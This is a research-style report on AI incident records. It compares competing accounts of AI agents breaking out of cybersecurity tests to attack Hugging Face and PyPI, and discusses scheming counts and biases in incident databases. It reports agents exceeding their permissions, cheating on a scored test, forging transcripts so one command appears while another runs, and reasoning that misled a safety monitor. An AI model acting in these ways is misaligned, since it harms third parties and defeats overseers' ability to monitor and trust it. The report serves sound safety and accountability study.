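The first search had missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which dates from January 2026. Anthropic found it while gathering transcripts for METR, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

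The search recovered all four, which is reassuring, but Claude is an imperfect judge of Claude's logs. One of Anthropic's monitors, which also runs on a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, but about 50% when Anthropic hid Mythos 5's reasoning. The talk of a simulation in that reasoning had persuaded the monitor, much as it had persuaded Anthropic's investigators in July.

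METR is supposed to provide an outside check. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that the access extends to internal systems. METR appears to have published nothing on the four incidents by early December. Its 20 October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate from the investigation and used a single internal Anthropic report from August as evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

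Some of the press quickly reported the new explanation. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) covered it for the security company Socket on 10 September. The headline and summary name the model's faults but leave out the open connection, so someone who read only those would miss the test setup's part in the incident, which July's account had emphasized. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) is about the AISI exercise, but readers could easily take its title to refer to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

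The September account was at first less accurate than the July one on two details. Anthropic wrote that the package had stayed online for about 90 minutes and that the research model had entered several systems. The next day it corrected these to less than an hour and one system, roughly what it had reported in July.

Databases can easily miss a revision like this one. At the OECD's monitor, the four-day window for any entry based on the July coverage would have closed a month before the September assessment. The AI Incident Database's editors could add the assessment to an existing entry, but only if they knew the explanation had changed. They won't learn that from the July post, which Anthropic promised to update if any details changed. Its only update note, dated 3 August, corrects the name of the evaluation in which OpenAI's incident occurred.

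## How the source of an account affects the cause it names

Anthropic gave two different explanations based on logs it had held all along. Separate parties have even more reason to differ, because they start with different evidence and different answers would hurt them. The victim, the developer, a team of outside investigators and the state of California have each given an account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so their explanations can be compared directly.

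### What each party could see

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions from the intrusion and correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out, but it didn't know which model the agents ran on. It suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or a freely downloadable model that had none. Both guesses imply that a hostile person started the attack, which was a reasonable inference from the stolen credentials but was wrong. The intrusion came from OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym evaluation. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to go outside the test environment.

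On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Both companies had also come across the same storage account in their investigations. All the parties now accept that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack.

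OpenAI took longer to settle on a description of the models. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it added that the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on the prototype and 5% on Sol.

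For that investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on their message board.

California subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27.

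| Account | Main evidence | Why the agents did it | Whose failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from its own systems | Unknown at first; later, to get answers to a test | It fixed flaws in its own data processing |
| OpenAI | Its models' transcripts, training runs and network logs | Cheating, persistence on impossible tasks and the influence of other agents | Misaligned models, and safeguards that it had not applied to the test |
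| METR and Redwood | Transcripts and messages from OpenAI | Mainly to learn how the test was scored | Mostly outside the agreed scope |
| California | OpenAI's publications and its answers to investigators | OpenAI built models that cheat and disobey instructions | OpenAI's management |

These accounts are less independent than they look. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly everything the public knows about the event comes from a few documents. METR worked from OpenAI's data, OpenAI drew on METR's findings for its own report, and California cites OpenAI's publications. Only Hugging Face had evidence from machines that OpenAI did not run. Its logs are good corroboration of who acted, but they don't record the reasoning behind the actions.

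### What the agents were after

OpenAI wrote in July that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken in to get test solutions. Hugging Face reached a similar view. METR's researchers, who had the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that the agents were mostly trying to work out how the test was scored, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim.

The order of events supports METR's account. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags (the hidden data they had to hand in) without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they reasoned that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would help them fool it. A search for answers can't explain why they kept going for days after they could generate the flags. OpenAI's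 version of the test didn't include the check they expected, so they could have handed in their flags and passed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's report, describes the imagined check but still lists looking up solutions online as a "primary driver". The two explanations need different fixes. Better protection for the answers would do little about agents that already have them, whereas a safe way to report a broken task and stop might remove much of the motive. OpenAI is now training models to report broken tasks and stop.

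METR and OpenAI both blame impossible tasks, but they count them differently. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI counts only the 22% of tasks that have never been solved. If both figures are right, models have solved some tasks in ways the creators did not intend.

The agents also influenced each other, which makes the cause harder to identify. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had received permission. That message was part of the first agent's environment, but it came from another agent that was probably running on the same model. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". A researcher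 told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why so many followed orders from unfamiliar agents, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not let it investigate.

### Whether OpenAI should have seen it coming

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

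The accounts disagree less about what happened than about how OpenAI's staff should have interpreted it. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed the first message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have". The blog post's wording comes closer to admitting fault, so a database editor who quoted only one document would misrepresent how much OpenAI had conceded.

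A count of more than 80 losses of control does not show how common they are without a definition of losing control and a total number of runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these ExploitGym experiments alone.

California also blames the models. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes the complaint as accusing OpenAI of developing "dangerous models that fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and deceive their monitors. Nguyen and colleagues expected talk of misalignment to help the company's defence, but here the state uses it against the company. OpenAI's reply still gives their view some support, since a spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

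OpenAI's critics make mistakes too. Nguyen and colleagues apply METR's figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alarm of 27 June, but those figures cover 8 to 13 July, after OpenAI had wiped the earlier board. The error makes the June decision look more reckless than the evidence supports. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. A reader would think the public could use it, but OpenAI had kept the prototype for internal research.

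METR had the best evidence of any outsider, but the terms of its inquiry limited the causes it could name. They excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. At OpenAI's request, METR also considered whether ExploitGym itself had contributed, which was a fair question, and in effect concluded that it had. METR could therefore fault the test but not the training or the management. According to The Decoder, METR has said elsewhere that a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and might take months.

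OpenAI gave METR free use of its models but no other payment, and could redact non-public information. METR found that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It stands by those conclusions, but said that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the editing. Readers can allow for that influence because METR disclosed it, whereas companies and plaintiffs seldom describe how their interests affected their wording.

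### Whether companies blame their users

There was no user to blame in the Hugging Face case, but in lawsuits over chatbot conversations, a person typed the requests and a company designed the product that generated the responses.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the suit cites people who allegedly used ChatGPT while planning violent crimes, and that the state's attorney general treats these cases as evidence of weak safeguards. OpenAI responded that it had implemented safety measures. The attorney general makes the allegations about OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge, and all the others "upon information and belief", the standard legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but can't yet vouch for. An incident record based on such a complaint contains a theory of the cause that no court has tested.

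OpenAI argued misuse much more explicitly in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued, blaming the product's design, which they said had fostered his dependence on it. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It said he had broken the terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. But on the day the parents sued, OpenAI had published a blog post conceding that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

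Misuse and weak design can both be but-for causes of the same death. OpenAI could test part of the design explanation by resampling the logged conversations with safeguards that hold up better over time. Resampling would show how the chatbot's replies might have changed, but not what the boy would have done after reading them. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal.

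Companies do not always blame users. In its second, longer explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. It attributed the problem to these changes and to its own decision to launch, not to the users who had supplied the ratings. OpenAI had released the model after automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

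This account deserves some extra trust because OpenAI admits faults in it that outsiders could not have found. It is still a hypothesis, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the new signal. The repair doesn't show which change caused the flattery either, because OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce it and then restored the previous model, which undid all the training changes at once.

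OpenAI again blamed its own model's misalignment after the Hugging Face break-in, as Anthropic did when it revised its account of the package attack. OpenAI's answer to the Raine family and Elon Musk's remark that Grok had been too compliant with its users pointed to users instead. In these cases, companies blamed their models in technical reports about events that no single user had caused, and pointed to users when they had to explain an injury or an embarrassing conversation. Concern about liability could explain this pattern, but so could the facts, since users did play a larger part in the second group. The cases are too few and too different from one another to tell these explanations apart.

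### The model as a witness

A model's account of its action can be either an explanation it writes afterwards, when somebody asks, or the reasoning it writes before it acts.

The apologies from the coding agents at Replit and PocketOS belong to the first kind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used simple arithmetic to show why such explanations are unreliable. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers and found that one internal pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

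Training can make models better at admitting what they did. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a version of GPT-5 that they had trained to write a separate confession after each answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. But these confessions are much weaker evidence of why the model broke a rule than of whether it did, which an investigator can often check in the logs anyway.

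Reasoning written before an action is more useful. In the Hugging Face case, it corrected a plausible mistake by Fortune (2026), which reported in July that "the AI didn’t know it was hacking". Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's technical postmortem and thought the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". OpenAI's transcripts contradict Fortune's claim. In them, one agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, that this was "arguably unauthorized", and that it would continue for the sake of a solution.

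Lemieux and Abouzeid use words such as "believed" only to report what a reasoning trace contains, not to make claims about the system's mental state. This is sensible because traces can leave out what influenced a model. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. These are old models, but the problem doesn't seem to be going away. Boone reports that OpenAI published research in November 2026 finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A trace can also mislead by what it includes. Mentions of a simulation in the trace of Anthropic's Mythos 5 led a monitor to conclude that the model's actions were harmless.

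In the Hugging Face case, the agents' record of their actions was less trustworthy than their reasoning in one respect. To deceive a scorer they imagined, agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, and METR doesn't know why. They may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading it.

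Investigators also relied on AI models to analyse the evidence. METR's researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts and only six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One described an incident without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively, and a second agent, asked to check that description, replied that it might have been too harsh. METR found no specific case of its analysis agents lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. Hugging Face avoided this conflict of interest partly by accident. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it used GLM-5.2, a model from another developer that it could run on its own machines.

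Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed METR to print only thirty verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, so many of the statements readers see are paraphrases.

### Headlines and how readers divide the blame

Most people learn about an incident from reporters, who depend on victims, companies and plaintiffs for their facts. A headline can also name a cause that the story does not support. The full headline of CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* ends with "after going rogue". The Associated Press story beneath it reports that the agents had "interacted" with government websites "in unexpected ways", that they had read publicly available information, and that OpenAI had found no evidence of a compromise. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) avoids this problem by putting "rogue" in quotation marks,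 and its summary gives the state's claim that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in.

News coverage can also misreport the details of an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

There is little experimental evidence on how such wording affects readers, and two of the most relevant studies concern art and cars. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues asked people about a computer-generated portrait. When the researchers described the software as an agent instead of a tool, participants saw it as more humanlike and divided the credit differently among the people involved. This suggests that a word like "rogue" could also shift blame, but findings about credit for a portrait may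 not apply to blame for a break-in.

In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Most of the incidents in this report also combine a fault in the model with a mistake by the people around it. If the result carries over, readers will tend to underrate the model's part once they hear about a human error. "Rogue" headlines may have the opposite effect, and neither experiment measured which effect is stronger.

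## What safety research can infer from collections of incidents

People who study hundreds of incident records together usually want to know which problems researchers should work on. Their argument tends to go like this:

1. The records are a fair sample of the harms that occur.
2. The cause labels on the records are correct.
3. The same causes will lead to harm in other systems.
4. So the problem with the commonest cause label deserves the most research.

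A type of failure can make up a smaller share of reported incidents even as the number of those failures rises. If failures from a lack of capability or robustness made up 40 of 100 incidents one year and 60 of 200 the next, their share would drop from 40% to 30% even though their number rose by half. MIT's *incident timeline*, which charts the labels that a program gave to the AI Incident Database, lists as one of its "insights" that the proportion of reported incidents attributed to such failures fell between 2021 and 2025. A funder could easily conclude from this, without checking the number, that unreliable AI has become a less urgent problem. MIT tells users of its tracker to treat trends as indicative only, because people report incidents voluntarily and the program still makes mistakes.

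The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that common problems need research. Missing confirmation steps might be the most common cause of deleted files, but adding them requires no new research. A rarer cause may also do far more damage.

### Which incidents enter a collection

The Agent Incident Registry's statistics depend heavily on which websites publish its records. Its main group consists of 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 81 of them (24%) involve realised harm. When Kumar and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of the websites that had first published the records, this share mostly fell between 15% and 38%. Leaving out the ten largest websites raised it to 40%. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm.

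The share varies so much because the registry combines very different kinds of disclosure.

| How the event became public | Records in the whole registry | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A vulnerability that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

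Across the registry, 38% of records involve realised harm. That share would have fallen to about a quarter, with no improvement in safety, if researchers had published twice as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations and the same tiny proportion of them had involved realised harm.

The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. In the main group, realised harm appears in 8% of records about assistants, 8% about systems that need human approval, 24% about semi-autonomous systems and 54% about fully autonomous ones. These figures are weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 23 of the 25 records about systems that need approval are reported vulnerabilities or demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosures, they got 42%, 41%, 34% and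 45%, in the same order. Some of those figures depend on groups of one or two records, so autonomy may still matter, but the registry isn't enough to establish that it does.

Of the records in which the registry lists the agent as having acted, 33% involve realised harm. Whether the agent acted is debatable in 113 records. Resolving all of these to make the figure as low or as high as possible would give 27% or 42%, a smaller effect than one might expect.

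Kumar and colleagues decline to infer how often agents fail, which vendors are riskiest or whether safeguards work. Their restraint makes the registry more credible, since their employer, a security vendor, would presumably benefit from alarming failure rates. They disclose this conflict of interest and say it could affect both collection and coding. They plan to let people request corrections through a process independent of the employer, but that process was not yet running when they froze the dataset in September 2026.

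Openness can also make a company look worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic system cards, which developers publish alongside their models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. A count by company would make Anthropic's models look seven times as troublesome as OpenAI's, but Anthropic may have disclosed more. METR can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

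Even a complete list of harms would lack a denominator. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × chance that a harm gets recorded

A count of incidents can rise because a product has become more popular, more dangerous or more newsworthy. The size of the rise also depends on whether entries or harms are counted. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries cover many people, so the estimated number of harms rose much more, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

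Harms with some causes can also be more likely to be recorded than others, which distorts each cause's share of the records. In a hypothetical year, AI agents cause 800 harms, 100 mainly because of the model and 700 mainly for other reasons. A disobedient AI is more newsworthy than a wrong setting, so 30% of the model-caused harms reach a database but only 10% of the others do. The database then contains 30 model-caused incidents and 70 others, so the model accounts for 30% of the recorded incidents but only 12.5% of the actual harms.

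### How coding errors change the shares

Coders still have to label those 100 records, and they will get some wrong. Their *sensitivity* is the proportion of model-caused records that they label as model-caused. Their *specificity* is the proportion of other records that they correctly label as something else. If *p* is the true proportion of model-caused records, then:

observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

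Suppose that sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.70, which are also invented numbers. The coders correctly blame the model in 24 of the 30 model-caused records, but they also blame it in 21 of the other 70:

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45

The model seems to have caused 45% of the incidents, but nearly half of the labels that attribute an incident to it are wrong. With the same error rates, coders would attribute 30% of incidents to the model even if it had caused none.

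Errors like these can change which cause appears most common. Suppose the scaffold caused 40 of the other 70 incidents and the operator caused 30, making the scaffold the most common cause. If the coders wrongly attribute 30% of the scaffold's incidents to the model, they label only 28 of them correctly. Even if they also attributed all six of the model-caused incidents they missed to the scaffold, the scaffold would have 34 labels and the model would have 45. A funder who relied on the labels to find the most common cause would prioritize the model instead of the scaffold.

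Researchers who knew the error rates could reverse the calculation:

*p* = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives 0.15 / 0.50, or the correct 30%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. But the estimate depends heavily on the error rates. If researchers thought specificity was 0.60, they would estimate that the model had caused 12.5% of incidents, and at 0.80 they would estimate 42%. To measure these rates, they would need records whose real causes they already knew, and could not rely on agreement between coders instead.

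Trends are somewhat more reliable. With the hypothetical error rates, a rise of ten percentage points in the true share appears as a rise of five, so the direction is right. But trends are reliable only while the error rates stay the same. A new labelling program could change them, as could headline writers using the word "rogue" more often.

### A count of apparent scheming

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has produced a widely reported count of AI misbehaviour. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They searched the social network X for screenshots of AI conversations and links to them, to find incidents that news-based databases miss.

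Their search terms matched 3,391,950 posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded most of these, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each remaining post from zero to nine, and 895 scored at least five. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues call these incidents "scheming-related", a much broader term than scheming. A single action against a user's wishes can qualify even if the AI hid nothing. Nearly three quarters of the incidents received a five, the lowest passing score, and none scored a nine.

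The count is useful for studying models only if it excludes behaviour with other explanations. Opus 4.6 did most of this filtering, using only each post and its images.

| Other explanation | What the instructions told Opus 4.6 to do | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | Give no points for deliberate manipulation, and few if prompting might explain the behaviour | An instruction that the screenshot leaves out |
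| An ordinary mistake by the model | Assume a mistake when in doubt | A mistake that looks like disobedience |
| A fault in the scaffold | Nothing specific | A broken tool, or software that lost part of the conversation |
| Staging | Require a transcript, and reject jokes, promotions and implausible evidence | A well-edited screenshot |
| A laboratory test | Mark it as an experiment, so that the count leaves it out | A test that the post doesn't mention |

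The lack of a rule for scaffold faults is the most serious gap when trying to separate model failures from scaffolding failures. In one incident, Claude reportedly wrote itself a message approving a deployment, deployed a website, and then said the message had come from the user. This may be deception, or the software may have mislabelled who wrote the message, leading the model to sincerely attribute it to the user. The screenshot would look much the same in either case. Similarly, a user who posted about careless work in the last week of the collection period might have been describing the effect of Anthropic's cut to Claude Code's default reasoning effort.

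The treatment of prompts is also open to dispute in the count's strongest case, MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, which is the only incident to score eight. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked into it further and concluded that strategic misalignment seemed a better explanation than malicious prompting. But a prompt can cause harm without being malicious, as the operator's untested "Don't stand down" line may have done.

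The scoring method is also vulnerable to false positives because the incidents it is meant to find are rare. Only about one in 200 of the posts that Opus 4.6 read scored five or more. If it had wrongly passed 0.5% of 183,420 irrelevant posts, it would have produced about 917 false reports, more than the 895 it found. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found good agreement between its scores and those of two human reviewers on 52 posts, but 52 posts are far too few to measure such a small error rate. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and Opus 4.6 had rejected every one, its real error rate could still have been above 5%. *scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a related problem in laboratory tests, where an automatic detector produced a false positive that its developers discovered only by reading the transcripts.

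Merging duplicates was also difficult. The program grouped five posts about Replit, and a later review split them into five incidents. According to the paper's descriptions, one was a round-up of several companies' failures, and two were later reports of events that other posts in the group had already described. The deletion of the database of 1,200 executives also happened in July 2025, three months before the collection period began. These errors affect only a few of the 698 incidents, and the program correctly treated 112 posts about one mass deletion of emails as a single incident.

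The growth in the number of incidents is better evidence than the total. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. If Opus 4.6 had wrongly passed a constant fraction of those posts, false reports would also have grown 1.7-fold, so they couldn't account for the whole rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be more capable models, wider use of agents, a change in what people post or a greater tendency to misbehave. To tell these apart, they would need to know how often a model had the opportunity to scheme and didn't.

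Later accounts of the count omit many of these cautions. In August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the Centre's observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the June figure. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed their agents' break-ins in July, which gave users a new reason to notice and post about misbehaviour. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) lists news of the original study as one incident in its monitor, and says the systems directly caused harm through deception. The update has its own entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Anyone counting the monitor's entries would therefore count the study and its update as two incidents, in addition to any separate entries for the events they cover.

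### Whether the same causes will recur

A correct cause label on a past incident may not apply to the next product. During the five months of the scheming count, companies released at least ten widely used models or agent frameworks. Replit has separated its databases and Railway now delays deletions, so labels describing those faults are out of date for those two companies, though other companies may still have the same faults.

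Similar harms can also have different causes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked six posts about Claude deleting data and found that each described a separate event. In one, a script deleted about ten times as many bookmarks as the user wanted. In another, Claude deleted user accounts without asking for confirmation. In a third, it emptied a Downloads folder because it hadn't checked some links that pointed there. The label "AI deleted data" could apply to all six, but the bookmark case may have been a programming error that a better test would catch, while the deleted accounts could have resulted from a missing confirmation step or from a model too prone to act without approval.

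Incident categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme based on the technology of a few years ago, before the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Revising the scheme keeps it useful but makes older records harder to compare with new ones.

Controlled comparisons can test whether the cause of an old failure still affects current models. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed old failures, current models repeated only some of them. Researchers can use a collection of records to choose which failures to reconstruct, but they can't use it to predict which ones will recur.

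### What researchers can still learn

One authentic record is enough to prove that a failure can happen, even without a representative sample. In a post that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, OpenAI's Codex was running in read-only mode. It acknowledged the restriction in its written reasoning, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file anyway. If the transcript is genuine, the restriction was not reliable, however rare the event. The model was not necessarily the main cause, since a properly enforced restriction would have stopped any model.

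An absence from the records is much less informative. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They explain that sandbagging is specific to tests, so they would not expect a search of everyday conversations to find it.

Records are also a good source of hypotheses. Several transcripts contain reasoning in which Google's Gemini wrongly assumes that an ordinary user is testing it. Researchers could give models a large set of ordinary requests, measure how often the models make this assumption, and check whether they behave differently when they do. Another screenshot appears to show that Claude's reasoning contained hidden text and that the separate model that summarises this reasoning for users refused to process it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues can't verify the screenshot, but a developer could search its own unsummarised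 logs for similar cases.

*Lessons from a chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn language. The comparison fits collections of screenshots, because people remember and share striking exchanges but never post thousands of dull ones. An investigator who forms a hypothesis from an impressive exchange still needs to test it by checking what the same system does under other conditions.

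Collections can also expose gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the information an agent receives from its tools. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases combine 17 tools with 62 attacks. All of them involve an attacker, but the registry contains 92 failures without one, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked for. By their mapping, the benchmark also covers only workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents, which are three of the registry's 12 kinds of product.

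The figure of 92 overstates the gap for language-model agents. Kumar and colleagues' more detailed figures imply that only 38 of the 92 belong to the main group of generative systems in which the agent acted. Another 44 are failures of other autonomous machines, which nobody would expect InjecAgent to cover. Still, 38 real failures show that an agent could pass every case in the benchmark and be dangerous when nobody is attacking it. The selection problems don't weaken this inference, because it doesn't depend on how common the failures are.

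InjecAgent is designed to test attacks, so its lack of tests without an attacker is a fault only if someone treats a good score as proof of general safety. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding tests that vary an agent's workload, permissions and chances of recovery with no attacker present. Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit deletion is one such test. The registry doesn't show how much effort each gap deserves, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using its counts to set priorities for benchmarks.

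Researchers can make claims about trends when they can estimate use as well as harm. Mengesha and colleagues begin by specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. For coding agents, a researcher might count the sessions each month in which the agent has permission to delete files and the user loses something they wanted. Mengesha and colleagues then separately estimate changes in use and changes in harms per use. They decline to classify the trend if the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, or if experts can't agree on one.

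Developers can better estimate how often incidents occur because they can search their own logs. Anthropic's first search of its evaluation logs implies that a model entered real systems in about one run in 23,500. This rate applies to cybersecurity tests, not ordinary use, and the search missed one incident.

Aviation has long used incident reports that can't supply rates. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send accounts of errors and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is voluntary and confidential. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA merges multiple reports of the same event and says its collection can't be used to estimate the total number of incidents or a stable trend. The reports are still useful because a single account of a confusing runway sign can prompt someone to inspect the sign. NASA's analysts can also ask the person who sent a report for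 missing details, and they warn the authorities that can fix the hazards.

AI incident collections have fewer advantages than aviation's, partly because outsiders write most of the records. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting near misses in AI, so the records contain little about errors that a person or a safeguard caught in time. Aviation also has formal crash investigations and separate counts of flights, so nobody has to use voluntary reports to establish why a crash happened or calculate a crash rate.
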